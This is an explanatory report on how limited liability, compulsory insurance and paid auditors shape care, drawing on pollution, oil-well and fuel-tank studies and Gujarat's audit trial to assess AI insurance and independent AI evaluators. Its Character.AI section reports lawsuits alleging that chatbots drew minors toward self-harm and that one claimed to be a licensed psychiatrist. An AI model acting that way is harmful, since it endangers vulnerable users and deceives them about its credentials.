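Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied what happened when some companies suddenly had less to lose. The US Superfund law makes the owners and operators of a toxic site pay for its cleanup, which costs an average of $43 million for sites on the national priority list. If a subsidiary owns the site and cannot pay, the government may try to collect from its parent company.

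Before 1998, it was easier in some regions than in others to hold a parent company liable for a subsidiary's pollution. Courts covering about half the plants in the study could make a parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary, and some of them required only that it had the power to control it. Elsewhere, a parent normally paid only if it had abused the corporate form, for instance through fraud. In 1998, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent anywhere in the country is liable only if it abused the corporate form or ran the polluting site itself. Ordinary oversight of a subsidiary is not enough.

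The ruling protected parents in the stricter regions and changed little for the rest. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups from 1994 to 2003, in a sample of 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. Their main estimates compare plants that belong to the same parent and plants that use the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, the newly protected plants released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. The increase was about 17% for plants with publicly traded parents. Plants with no parent company showed no increase, so a regional boom or a change in local attitudes probably does not explain the result.

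The plants did not measurably increase production or employment. Pollution-preventing changes to equipment and production processes became 15–17% less common, while cheaper measures such as better record keeping did not change. The extra pollution came mainly from financially weak subsidiaries. This fits the theory, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay.

An increase of 5–9% is modest, but the change in the law was also modest, because the subsidiaries still owed the full cleanup cost and other environmental rules still applied to them. The study is therefore good evidence that capping losses reduces care, but it does not show how careless a company with almost nothing to lose would be.

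In a study described by the Strategic Management Society, one more layer of subsidiaries was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, a much larger figure. This is only a correlation, and companies with dirtier operations may choose to have more layers.

### What happened when Texas made oil producers insure

Texas, by contrast, passed a law in 2001 requiring oil and gas producers to buy private insurance for environmental damage that they could not pay for themselves. Insurers based the price on a producer's finances and safety record (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019). Each producer had to comply when it renewed its annual license between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had already assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when to comply.

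Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that the rule greatly improved small producers' environmental records and reduced their output. Most of the lost output moved to larger companies with better records. The table, from the paper's online appendix, shows the percentage of producers that left the industry each year. Years begin in March.

| Size of producer | 2001 | 2002 (rule takes effect) | 2003 |
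|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Producers that left the industry had often abandoned wells without sealing them. After the rule, the number of these orphan wells per lease fell by 65% overall and by 76% among the smallest four-fifths of producers. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%. Small producers accounted for this improvement, while the violation rate of large ones hardly changed. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) fell by 69% per active drilling rig.

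The blowout figure is the weakest of these results because it compares statewide totals before and after the law and cannot show which companies improved. The evidence on exits is stronger because neighboring Louisiana had no similar jump in exits in 2002, which makes a fall in oil prices or another national event an unlikely cause.

Part of the improvement came from producers with the worst records leaving, and they may not have become more careful before they left. An insurance requirement for AI could also reduce harm by removing developers that can't get affordable insurance, even if the remaining ones behave as before. Society would gain from this if the lost products did more harm than good, as Boomhower thinks may have been true of some of the lost oil production.

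The Texas rule did not solve the problem of abandoned wells. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that taxpayers were bearing a growing share of the burden, and that a new state law requires operators to plug wells idle for at least 15 years. The state need not start enforcing the law until September 2027. Cover is often too small. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of 13 states, the bonds required by the state would not pay the average cost of plugging an orphan well.

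Companies can also sell a liability to a buyer who will never pay it. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman) follows hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. About 8% of wells change operators in a typical year, and the least valuable wells change hands most often, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Five years after a sale, a well that no longer produces is 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than one that was never sold. The gap is about 9 points if a large company sold the well to a small one.

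Some of these sales make economic sense, since a small company with low costs can keep an old well running for longer. The equivalent in AI would be a rich developer leaving the riskiest uses of its model to small companies. Whether that would reduce the developer's liability depends on whom the courts hold responsible.

### Fuel tanks and the price of insurance

Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that compulsory insurance can work where fines and safety rules do not, because small companies can escape fines by going bankrupt and regulators cannot inspect all of them. An official can check whether a gas station is insured much more easily than whether it maintains its tanks properly. They found that insurance reduced toxic releases from underground fuel tanks. According to R Street Institute's *Insurance markets in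 environmental regulation*, they compared states that relied on private insurance, such as Michigan, with states that handled inspection and cleanup themselves, such as Illinois and Indiana.

A companion study measures the size of the effect. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required tank owners to have cover for leaks, usually at least $1 million. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a public fund that provided it. The funds got most of their money from fuel taxes and charged every owner the same small fee, however old or rusty the tank. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 Michigan tank owners had to buy private insurance.

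*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, by Yin and Kunreuther, covers about 236,000 tanks over 14 years. Michigan's leak rate fell by 61% after the change, from 6.51 to 2.56 a year per 100 facilities. In Illinois it fell by 46%, from 5.23 to 2.82. Leaks fell everywhere partly because federal law required owners to protect old tanks from corrosion by 1998. The paper attributes a reduction of more than 20% to private insurance, or over 3,000 avoided leaks in eight years that would have cost more than $400 million.

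The private insurers' prices explain why owners responded. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. In a Cato Institute article, the researchers calculate that choosing a double-walled tank would save more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value, and add at most $3,000 to the purchase price. A leak also raised the premium by 10–20%.

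The Michigan study compares insurance at a flat price with insurance priced by risk, and the flat price led to more leaks. A government program that covers AI developers for a standard fee could likewise lead to more accidents. The study does not test whether capped losses reduce care, because the owners had insurance both before and after 1995.

### When insurance makes companies less careful

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* offers a framework for explaining why insurance reduces harm in some industries but not others. In this framework, insurance has a "net regulatory effect" if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that coverage creates, and a "net hazard effect" if they do not.

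The framework has two steps. The first is to identify what made the company too careless before it had insurance. A shortage of assets is the standard example, but the paper adds others, such as races for market share, overconfident founders and the hope of a government bailout. If a company already takes the right amount of care, insurance has nothing to correct. The second step is to determine whether the insurer is able and willing to correct the problem, which depends on the type of policyholder, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the insurance market.

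The paper finds that insurers have the greatest potential to increase care when the risk is a rare catastrophe that would hurt third parties. They can add less for many ordinary product failures, because customers already punish sellers for those. Insurers also cannot replace the police, because a company cannot buy insurance for harm it does on purpose.

The size of the accident also matters in the running example. Suppose the developer with $700 million buys a $2 billion policy that pays before the developer does. Testing reduces the insurer's expected payout, but the premium may not fall by as much. The last column shows how much of the reduction in expected payout the insurer must pass on through a lower premium for the developer to have as much reason to test as it had without insurance.

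| Harm from the accident | Developer's loss without insurance | Developer's loss with insurance | Share that must reach the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | Nothing | 100% |
| $1 billion | $700 million | Nothing | 70% |
| $2 billion | $700 million | Nothing | 35% |
| $2.4 billion | $700 million | $400 million | 15% |
| $10 billion | $700 million | $700 million | 0% |

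If the developer could have paid for the whole accident itself, even a perfectly informed insurer can at most restore the incentive for care that insurance removed. In the $10 billion accident, the developer loses everything with or without insurance, so any premium discount for testing adds to its incentive. Insurance is therefore most likely to reduce care when the developer could pay for the losses itself and the insurer cannot tell careful companies from careless ones.

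### Why cyber insurers and nuclear insurers have different records

Cyber insurers have done little to reduce their customers' exposure to cyberattacks, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). They mostly assess customers with long questionnaires, which miss technical details such as how a company has set up its encryption. Many therefore base premiums on revenue or industry, so a company that spends more on security may save nothing on its insurance. More thorough checks would annoy customers, who could move to a less demanding insurer.

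The insurers also lacked data, because for years the law did not require companies to report most attacks other than breaches of personal data. Some insurers' claims files still don't record which safeguards a victim had in place, because of fear of lawsuits. Attackers also kept changing their methods. Ransomware claims jumped unexpectedly in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

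This account of why insurers had little influence is persuasive, but it does not measure their effect, because Schwarcz and Wolff do not compare insured companies with similar uninsured ones. The Texas and Michigan studies, by contrast, compare companies before and after a change in the law. High deductibles in some cyber policies also limit the moral hazard by leaving customers with part of the loss.

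Nuclear insurers look much more capable. Their surcharges tend to match the government regulator's findings, which shows that they can detect poor care. They cover a small number of similar plants through a single pool, so an operator that dislikes an inspection cannot switch to a more lenient insurer. But nobody can say how many accidents the insurers prevented. Every American operator had to buy the cover, so there are no uninsured plants to compare, and the government and the industry's own institute inspected the same plants.

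AI has features of both industries. A few companies build the most advanced models, and the possible losses are enormous, as with nuclear power. But the technology changes faster than cyberattacks, and many incidents stay secret. Experts also disagree about which safeguards work, whereas a tank insurer knew that a double wall stops leaks. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore expect insurers to struggle more with many AI risks than they did with cyber risks. They make an exception for harms such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and common enough for insurers to count.

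Trout is more hopeful about insurance than Schwarcz and Wolff, partly because they describe ordinary insurers competing for a wide range of customers, while Trout's proposed mutual would cover only a few large developers, and only for catastrophes. The cyber insurance record is strong evidence against relying on ordinary policies but weaker evidence against a nuclear-style pool, though such a pool would still have to find out which precautions make an AI model safer.

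### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI runs an app with chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who, according to the lawsuit, had fallen in love with one of the chatbots. Early in 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several cases from families in states including Colorado, Florida, Texas and New York (Los Angeles Times, *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets*). Character.AI also introduced new limits for minors.

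More claims followed in January, when Kentucky's attorney general alleged that the chatbots had led children into self-harm. In May, Pennsylvania sued over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

In October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises the settlement of its debts. The company's owner estimated both its assets and its liabilities at $50–100 million, according to Mint. The company hopes to resolve all the legal claims against it together through bankruptcy, including investigations by US states and foreign regulators. Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property, and the company planned to sell the business by early December or close it if no suitable buyer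 appeared.

The case shows that a developer's ability to pay can become a problem in ordinary injury suits, without any catastrophe. People with open claims will probably have to share a limited sum with other creditors. The estimates are too broad to show whether the company owes more than it owns.

They also do not show that lawsuits caused the bankruptcy. Character.AI was losing $8–9 million a month, mostly because of the cost of computing power and skilled staff. At that rate, assets of $50–100 million would have lasted six months to a year even if nobody had sued. The chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems together.

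We also can't tell from the bankruptcy whether the company took less care because it had little to lose. We would need to know what a richer company would have done with the same product. If anything, the new limits for minors suggest that pressure can change the behavior of a company of this size, although the company was facing bad publicity and political attention as well as lawsuits.

Character.AI's history also shows how quickly an AI company's assets can shrink. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. Google licensed its technology and rehired its two founders in 2024, and Disney later hired its chief executive and several of its technical staff. A court can divide up a company's cash but cannot make its engineers stay, so the value they contribute may be lost to claimants. The families who also sued Google had a defendant that could certainly pay.

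### What the largest developers could lose

Insurers that specialize in AI believe the largest developers, by contrast, are building up potential liabilities of tens or possibly hundreds of billions of dollars, Hindustan Times reported. Those insurers benefit when people worry about AI risk, so their estimates may be high. Anthropic, with about $131 billion on hand, could pay tens of billions but not several hundred billion.

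The Texas insurance rule barely affected large producers, which fits the idea that a cap matters little to a company that can pay. For a $10 billion accident like the one in the running example, the evidence on capped losses therefore applies mainly to smaller developers and companies that build products on other developers' models.

A large developer could still cap its losses by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. If courts followed *Bestfoods*, victims could collect only from the subsidiary unless the parent had run the risky work itself. In Akey and Appel's study, pollution rose most among subsidiaries of publicly traded companies. But the increase came mainly from subsidiaries whose parents already had environmental liabilities or were close to financial distress, so a financially healthy developer might respond less.

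### What AI insurance covers today

The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks covered by insurance fall under policies that neither include nor exclude losses caused by AI. Businesses that use AI may therefore be covered without knowing it, or may believe they are covered and find out after a loss that the insurer disagrees. An insurer that has not decided whether it covers a risk is also unlikely to reward anyone for reducing it.

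Insurers are starting to decide whether to cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering more, including one for AI agents. AIG and Chubb are among the insurers that can use the existing exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to use other insurers.

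An insurance exclusion gives a company more reason to be careful if the company can pay for the losses its insurer won't cover. The exclusion adds little incentive for a company with few assets, and it may leave that company's victims with nothing.

Policies written specifically for AI have low coverage limits. Under Munich Re's $50 million limit, the developer in the running example could save at most $500,000 on its premium by testing, since the tests cut the chance of a full payout by one percentage point. Testing already saves the developer $7 million, so the total saving would be at most $7.5 million, while the tests cost $10 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone will sell it.

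Start-ups such as Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, both with links to the Lloyd's of London market, are trying to supply more insurance. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policy changes to help the market grow and presents insurance as a way to speed up the use of AI. Other writers have proposed compulsory schemes, and some industry officials want the US government to provide a liability backstop.

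More insurance would help victims and reassure customers, but it would not necessarily make developers more careful. A backstop that was free, or that charged every developer the same price, would resemble the fuel-tank funds that Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up. Those funds made coverage available to every gas station, and tanks leaked more than they did under private insurance.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, has suggested using insurance to strengthen a voluntary industry agreement on safety. An insurer could in some cases refuse to cover executives' personal liability if someone had reported a safety problem internally under the agreement. This would put executives' own money at risk, which might motivate care even when the company could not pay for the damage. But it would also give executives a reason to discourage such reports.

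### What evidence would settle the question

Counting catastrophes would take far too long. In the running example, testing cuts the chance of disaster from 2% to 1% per release. A study would need about 2,300 releases with testing and 2,300 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Near misses are ten times as common in the example, so about 200 releases of each kind would be enough. Even 200 releases is a lot for the most advanced models, but it is realistic for the products that many companies build on them.

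A study could also measure safety effort directly, as Akey and Appel did by counting changes to equipment. For AI, it could track hours spent on testing, money spent on security and how long releases were delayed. Researchers would need these records from before any new insurance rule took effect.

A government that required AI insurance could make it easier to compare insured and uninsured developers by giving them different start dates. Texas brought producers under its law month by month, which let Boomhower compare companies that already had cover with companies that did not yet need it. Comparing states would be less useful for AI than it was for fuel tanks, because a tank stays in one state and developers sell the same model in all of them.

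If capped losses are the main reason developers take too little care, an insurance requirement should make developers with few assets more careful or push them out of the market, while changing little for rich ones. If rich developers improved just as much, the more likely explanation would be that they had underestimated the risk and revised their estimates after seeing insurers' prices.

Insurers could resolve much of the dispute over cyber insurance by running a randomized trial. They could give some AI customers, chosen at random, a full technical inspection and base their premiums on the results. The rest would fill out a questionnaire and pay premiums based on revenue. All customers would need the same strict duty to report incidents, as tank owners had, because otherwise one group might look safer only because it hid more. If the inspected companies had no fewer incidents than the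 others, Schwarcz and Wolff's pessimism would apply even to insurers that make a serious effort.

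## Do evaluators report honestly when developers pay them?

Economists have run a randomized trial of evaluators' honesty, but with pollution auditors rather than AI evaluators. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked for two years with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. They changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors at about half of the factories in their sample, and compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements.

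### Gujarat's auditors before the reform

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit an annual audit. The factory hires and pays a certified auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and reports to the factory and the regulator. The rules looked strict, because a team could audit at most 15 factories a year, an audit firm could keep a client for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

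Audit prices suggested that many auditors weren't taking the measurements. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. In interviews, auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000.

Engineering colleges then repeated some of the measurements without warning. Auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of factories in a narrow band just under the limit, but the colleges found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied. A reading just under the limit suited auditors and factories because the auditor could write it down without taking a sample and it attracted little attention.

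### What the reform changed

The trial covered 473 factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random to factories in the reformed group, so a factory could not choose a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. The colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

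Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some auditors still cheated, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the system and not from better auditors joining it.

Compared with the other factories, these factories also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest cleaned up their wastewater, but the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This pattern arose because only the worst polluters had much to fear from honest reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the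 limit. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the estimated fall, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The trial tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. But reports had already improved in the first year, when every auditor earned the same. Higher pay alone probably does not explain that earlier improvement, because doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more and the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher. An auditor who cared only about that year's profit would have kept the extra money and continued inventing readings, so the repeat measurements probably mattered too.

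### What AI regulators could copy

The central fund would be the easiest part to copy, because it works with any number of companies. A government could charge each large developer a fee and pay the evaluators itself, so no developer could withhold money after a bad report.

Random assignment is harder when there are only a few qualified evaluators and they do different kinds of work. An evaluator that specializes in biological weapons cannot replace one that studies a model's internal workings. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer operates, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this takes a long time. But assignment can be useful without being random. If an official chose between two suitable evaluators, the developer still couldn't pick the lenient one or dismiss the strict one.

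Repeat checks are in one way easier for AI, because a saved copy of a model stays the same while a factory's emissions change from week to week. A second evaluator can therefore run the same test on the same model. But checkers would have to cover a larger share of reports. If they revisit 20% of factories at random, a team that reports on 15 factories has a 96% chance of being checked at least once. At that rate, an AI evaluator that writes two reports a year would have only a 36% chance. With so few reports, a regulator could check most of them.

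Gujarat's accuracy bonus would need a different design for AI evaluators. It ranked auditors against each other, and 27 audit firms worked under the new system in the second year. With only four AI evaluators, a ranking would depend too much on luck and on which models each one got, so a fixed standard of accuracy would be fairer.

Gujarat also had a regulator that could shut a factory down. American state laws don't make a model's release depend on what an evaluator finds, so an honest report would affect a developer mainly through courts, customers and insurers.

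### Who pays for credit ratings

A small group of evaluators might protect their reputations more carefully than Gujarat's many audit firms did. Duflo and colleagues agree that concern for reputation tends to keep auditors honest more effectively in concentrated markets, but add that recent American history shows it is not enough without oversight.

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of rating agencies. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, one agency paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency that rated collateralized debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles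 of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them.

The payers in these studies weren't assigned at random, so other differences between the agencies or teams might explain some of the results. But the link with the amount of business at stake is what one would expect if agencies favored valuable clients.

In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which borrowers had to pay for ratings upfront. This stops a borrower from refusing to pay for a bad rating, but not from choosing another agency next time. OpenAI's policy of paying assessors regardless of their results has the same limitation.

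### Accountants with less to lose

Richer auditors may also work more carefully, because they have more to lose. *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (Dye, 1993) treats an auditor's wealth as a kind of bond, since an auditor can lose no more than it has.

British audit firms became limited liability partnerships, which protect partners' personal property from claims over their colleagues' mistakes. In *The Consequences of Protecting Audit Partners' Personal Assets from the Threat of Liability*, Lennox and Li (2012) found little sign that audit quality fell after the change. The firms could still lose their own assets, their reputations and their right to practice. The study suggests that evaluators can do without some personal liability, but it does not show that evaluators with almost nothing to lose would work just as hard.

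### How checks and penalties produce effort

*Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) models how hard an auditor chooses to work when somebody may check the result. The auditor always reports what it finds, so the model covers careless evaluators but not dishonest ones.

Applied to AI, the evaluator examines a model that may be dangerous. If it is, the evaluator finds the danger with probability β, which measures its effort. Effort costs ½kβ², so each improvement costs more than the last. If the evaluator misses the danger and clears the model, an overseer discovers the mistake with probability a, and the evaluator then loses L. The evaluator chooses

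β = Pr(bad)·a·L/k,

where Pr(bad) is the chance that the model is dangerous. At that point, a little more effort costs exactly as much as it saves in expected penalties.

Suppose k is $10 million and half of all models are dangerous, as in the paper. Finding 20% of the dangers then costs the evaluator $200,000 per model. The table shows how often the overseer must check to make that expense worthwhile for the evaluator.

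| Most the evaluator can lose | Checking rate needed to find 20% of dangers | Share found if the overseer checks everything |
|---|---|---|
| $8 million | 50% | 40% |
| $5 million | 80% | 25% |
| $4 million | 100% | 20% |
| $2 million | Not possible | 10% |

The overseer can check half as often if it doubles the penalty, as long as the evaluator has enough to lose. Limited liability caps the penalty, so an evaluator with $2 million in assets and future income cannot lose more than that. Once the penalty reaches this cap and the overseer checks everything, the overseer can raise the evaluator's effort further only by paying for it.

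Dangerous models are presumably much rarer than one in two. If the chance that a model is dangerous is 2%, as for the untested model in the running example, an evaluator with $8 million at stake would find only 1.6% of dangers even if the overseer checked everything. Few of the models it tested would be dangerous, so it would risk little by being careless.

Planted faults would also help here. If officials hid a fault in a quarter of the models an evaluator saw, they would know the right answer for those models. The evaluator with $8 million at stake would then work hard enough to find about 20% of the faults, provided it could not tell planted faults from real ones. Duflo and colleagues mention that Rahman (2012) recommended a similar approach in theory, in which the payer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it.

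### Whether experts or inspectors should do the checking

Gao and colleagues mainly ask who should check auditors' work. American accountants used to review each other's work, but a 2002 law moved oversight of public-company audits to a new inspection board. In the model, peer reviewers get a hint about which reports are wrong and then decide how much to check. Inspectors get no hint but can commit to a checking rate in advance.

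If reviewers decide whether to pay for checks only after the evaluation, those who expect evaluators to be careful see little point in paying. Evaluators who anticipate this become less careful. Reviewers can avoid this problem by committing in advance.

The next table continues the example, with half of all models dangerous. It assumes that the cost of checking rises the same way as the cost of effort, and that missing a danger costs the overseer 80% of the overseer's equivalent of k.

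| Who checks | Mistakes discovered, $8 million at stake | Dangers found | Mistakes discovered, $2 million at stake | Dangers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with no hint, deciding afterwards | 37% | 15% | 39% | 4% |
| Inspector committed in advance | 48% | 19% | 42% | 4% |
| Expert who can always spot a wrong report | 80% | 32% | 80% | 8% |

Inspectors do better than reviewers with no special knowledge, and experts do better than inspectors if their hints are good enough. But none of them gets much effort from an evaluator with only $2 million to lose. The inspector even checks less often in that case, because each check produces less extra effort. So an overseer that weighs its own costs would not check more to make up for the limited penalty.

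AI evaluators could review each other, and they would know better than most officials where to look. But reviewers may go easy on people who will later review them, a danger Gao and colleagues don't mention. This danger would be serious because there are so few AI evaluators.

### When reputation makes evaluators too cautious

An evaluator that fears for its reputation may also be too strict. Everyone can see the mistake if it clears a model that later does harm, but if it wrongly advises against a release and the model is held back, no one finds out that the model was safe.

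Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, model an adviser who recommends either a safe option or a risky project. The adviser wants what the organization wants but also cares about looking competent. Observers learn nothing about the adviser's ability from safe advice. A risky recommendation raises the adviser's reputation if the project succeeds and lowers it if the project fails. In borderline cases the adviser expects to lose reputation by recommending the project, and so turns down some projects the organization would want.

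The cheapest way to get an overly cautious evaluator to clear more models is to pay it when a model it cleared fails, because a bonus for success mostly goes to clearances it would have made anyway. Suppose an organization wants an evaluator to clear any model that the evaluator is at least 80% sure is safe, and the evaluator needs an extra $10,000 in expected pay to clear a model at that threshold. A success bonus would have to be $12,500. If the evaluator is 90% sure on average about the models it clears, the bonus would cost an average of $11,250 per clearance. A payment after failure would have to be $50,000, but the organization would make it for only one clearance in ten, at an average cost of $5,000 per clearance.

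For AI safety, such a payment could do more harm than good. The theoretical model leaves out hidden effort, but an evaluator that earned $50,000 whenever an AI system it had cleared went wrong would have less reason to look for faults. Lukyanov and colleagues also suggest a gentler form of protection, a record of whether the decision was defensible when the adviser made it. This would protect an evaluator that searched thoroughly and was unlucky, but not one that hardly searched.

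Evaluators that depend on developers for work also face pressure to be lenient. In Gujarat, a reputation for leniency helped an audit firm find clients. An evaluator that answers only to donors and the public is more likely to be too cautious. Excessive caution is less dangerous than leniency if the possible harm is enormous, but it can delay useful models, and officials may stop listening to an evaluator that raises too many false alarms.

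### How AI evaluators get their money

METR takes no money from AI companies and, according to its website, refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does use a large amount of free access to the companies' models. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European Union's AI Office.

Refusing developers' money makes it harder for an evaluator to compete for staff and leaves it dependent on donors. Elizabeth Barnes of METR has explained that METR needs researchers whom the developers also want to hire, because it has to judge increasingly complex safety arguments. Donors have been generous so far, but they could lose interest, and they may have their own views about AI.

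Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues instead in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair pay, as they do in larger, established industries. That would let more organizations enter the field, but Gujarat shows the risk when the paying company also chooses the evaluator and nobody checks the results.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

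METR did its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says people should not regard that work as an audit. METR's terms have improved a great deal since then.

Under the arrangement Anthropic announced in October 2026, METR can publish its findings with only narrow redactions. It may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators on Anthropic's middle tier can also publish without permission, but those on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, cannot.

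In March 2026, METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic had redacted five passages, citing intellectual property for four of them. METR (2026) said that one of those four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It concluded that publishing the five passages would not have told the public much more about the risk. Outsiders still have to trust METR's judgment, but Anthropic could have used the redactions to hide a serious problem only if METR had kept quiet about it.

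OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire give the company more control. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Under these terms, six people will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable, and they can explain how the redactions affect their conclusions. If an employee tells them something important, they can publish it only if they confirm it independently or OpenAI formally vouches for it. If OpenAI declines to vouch for it, they can say so. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

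In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will help OpenAI debug models during training and will publish what it discovers, but its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers. This work has a different purpose from an audit. An evaluator that helps build a model's safeguards may find it awkward to criticize them later.

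### Who can end the arrangement

The companies entered these arrangements voluntarily. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a general promise to use independent evaluators does not protect any particular evaluator from being replaced. If OpenAI disliked Apollo's reports, it could let the four months run out and choose another evaluator without breaking a contract.

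The threat of losing access can affect even an evaluator that takes no money from developers. METR, for example, could not do much of its work without access to their systems. Suppose an evaluator finds a serious fault. If it reports the fault, there is a 20% chance that the developer will not invite it back, and it values future access at $5 million. Reporting therefore has an expected cost of $1 million. If the evaluator hides the fault and is found out, it loses $10 million in future funding, so it gains by reporting only if the chance of discovery is above 10%.

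Evaluators' record is better than this calculation might suggest. METR has reported new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*. In November 2026, it also criticized Anthropic's account of how fast AI was accelerating the company's research. Both companies kept working with METR after its early criticisms. These cases show that an evaluator without developer funding can publish unwelcome findings and keep its access. They are weaker evidence about evaluators that depend on developers for income, or about findings that would stop a profitable release.

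Outright lies may also be less of a risk in AI than in Gujarat, because a developer that chooses the question, the staff and the documents can get a favorable report from an honest evaluator.

### Comparing the remedies

Most of the proposed remedies either make honesty less costly for the evaluator or make dishonesty more dangerous.

| Remedy | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Donor funding | The evaluator has no fee to lose | The developer still controls access |
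| Central fund | The developer cannot withhold payment | The developer may still choose the evaluator |
| Assignment by an outsider | The developer cannot replace a strict evaluator | Few evaluators can do each kind of work |
| Repeat checks and planted faults | False or careless reports are easier to discover | The checkers need rare skills |
| Larger penalties | The evaluator has more to lose | They stop at what the evaluator owns and encourage excessive caution |
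| Freedom to publish and to describe redactions | Outsiders learn when the developer has removed something | It cannot reveal what the evaluator never saw |

In the example above, outside assignment with guaranteed access would remove the $1 million cost of honesty, so even a small chance of discovery would make honest reporting worthwhile. Repeat checks that uncovered half of all hidden faults would also make it worthwhile, even if the developer could still drop the evaluator. A regulator that cannot assign evaluators could therefore do a lot to encourage honest reporting through checks alone.

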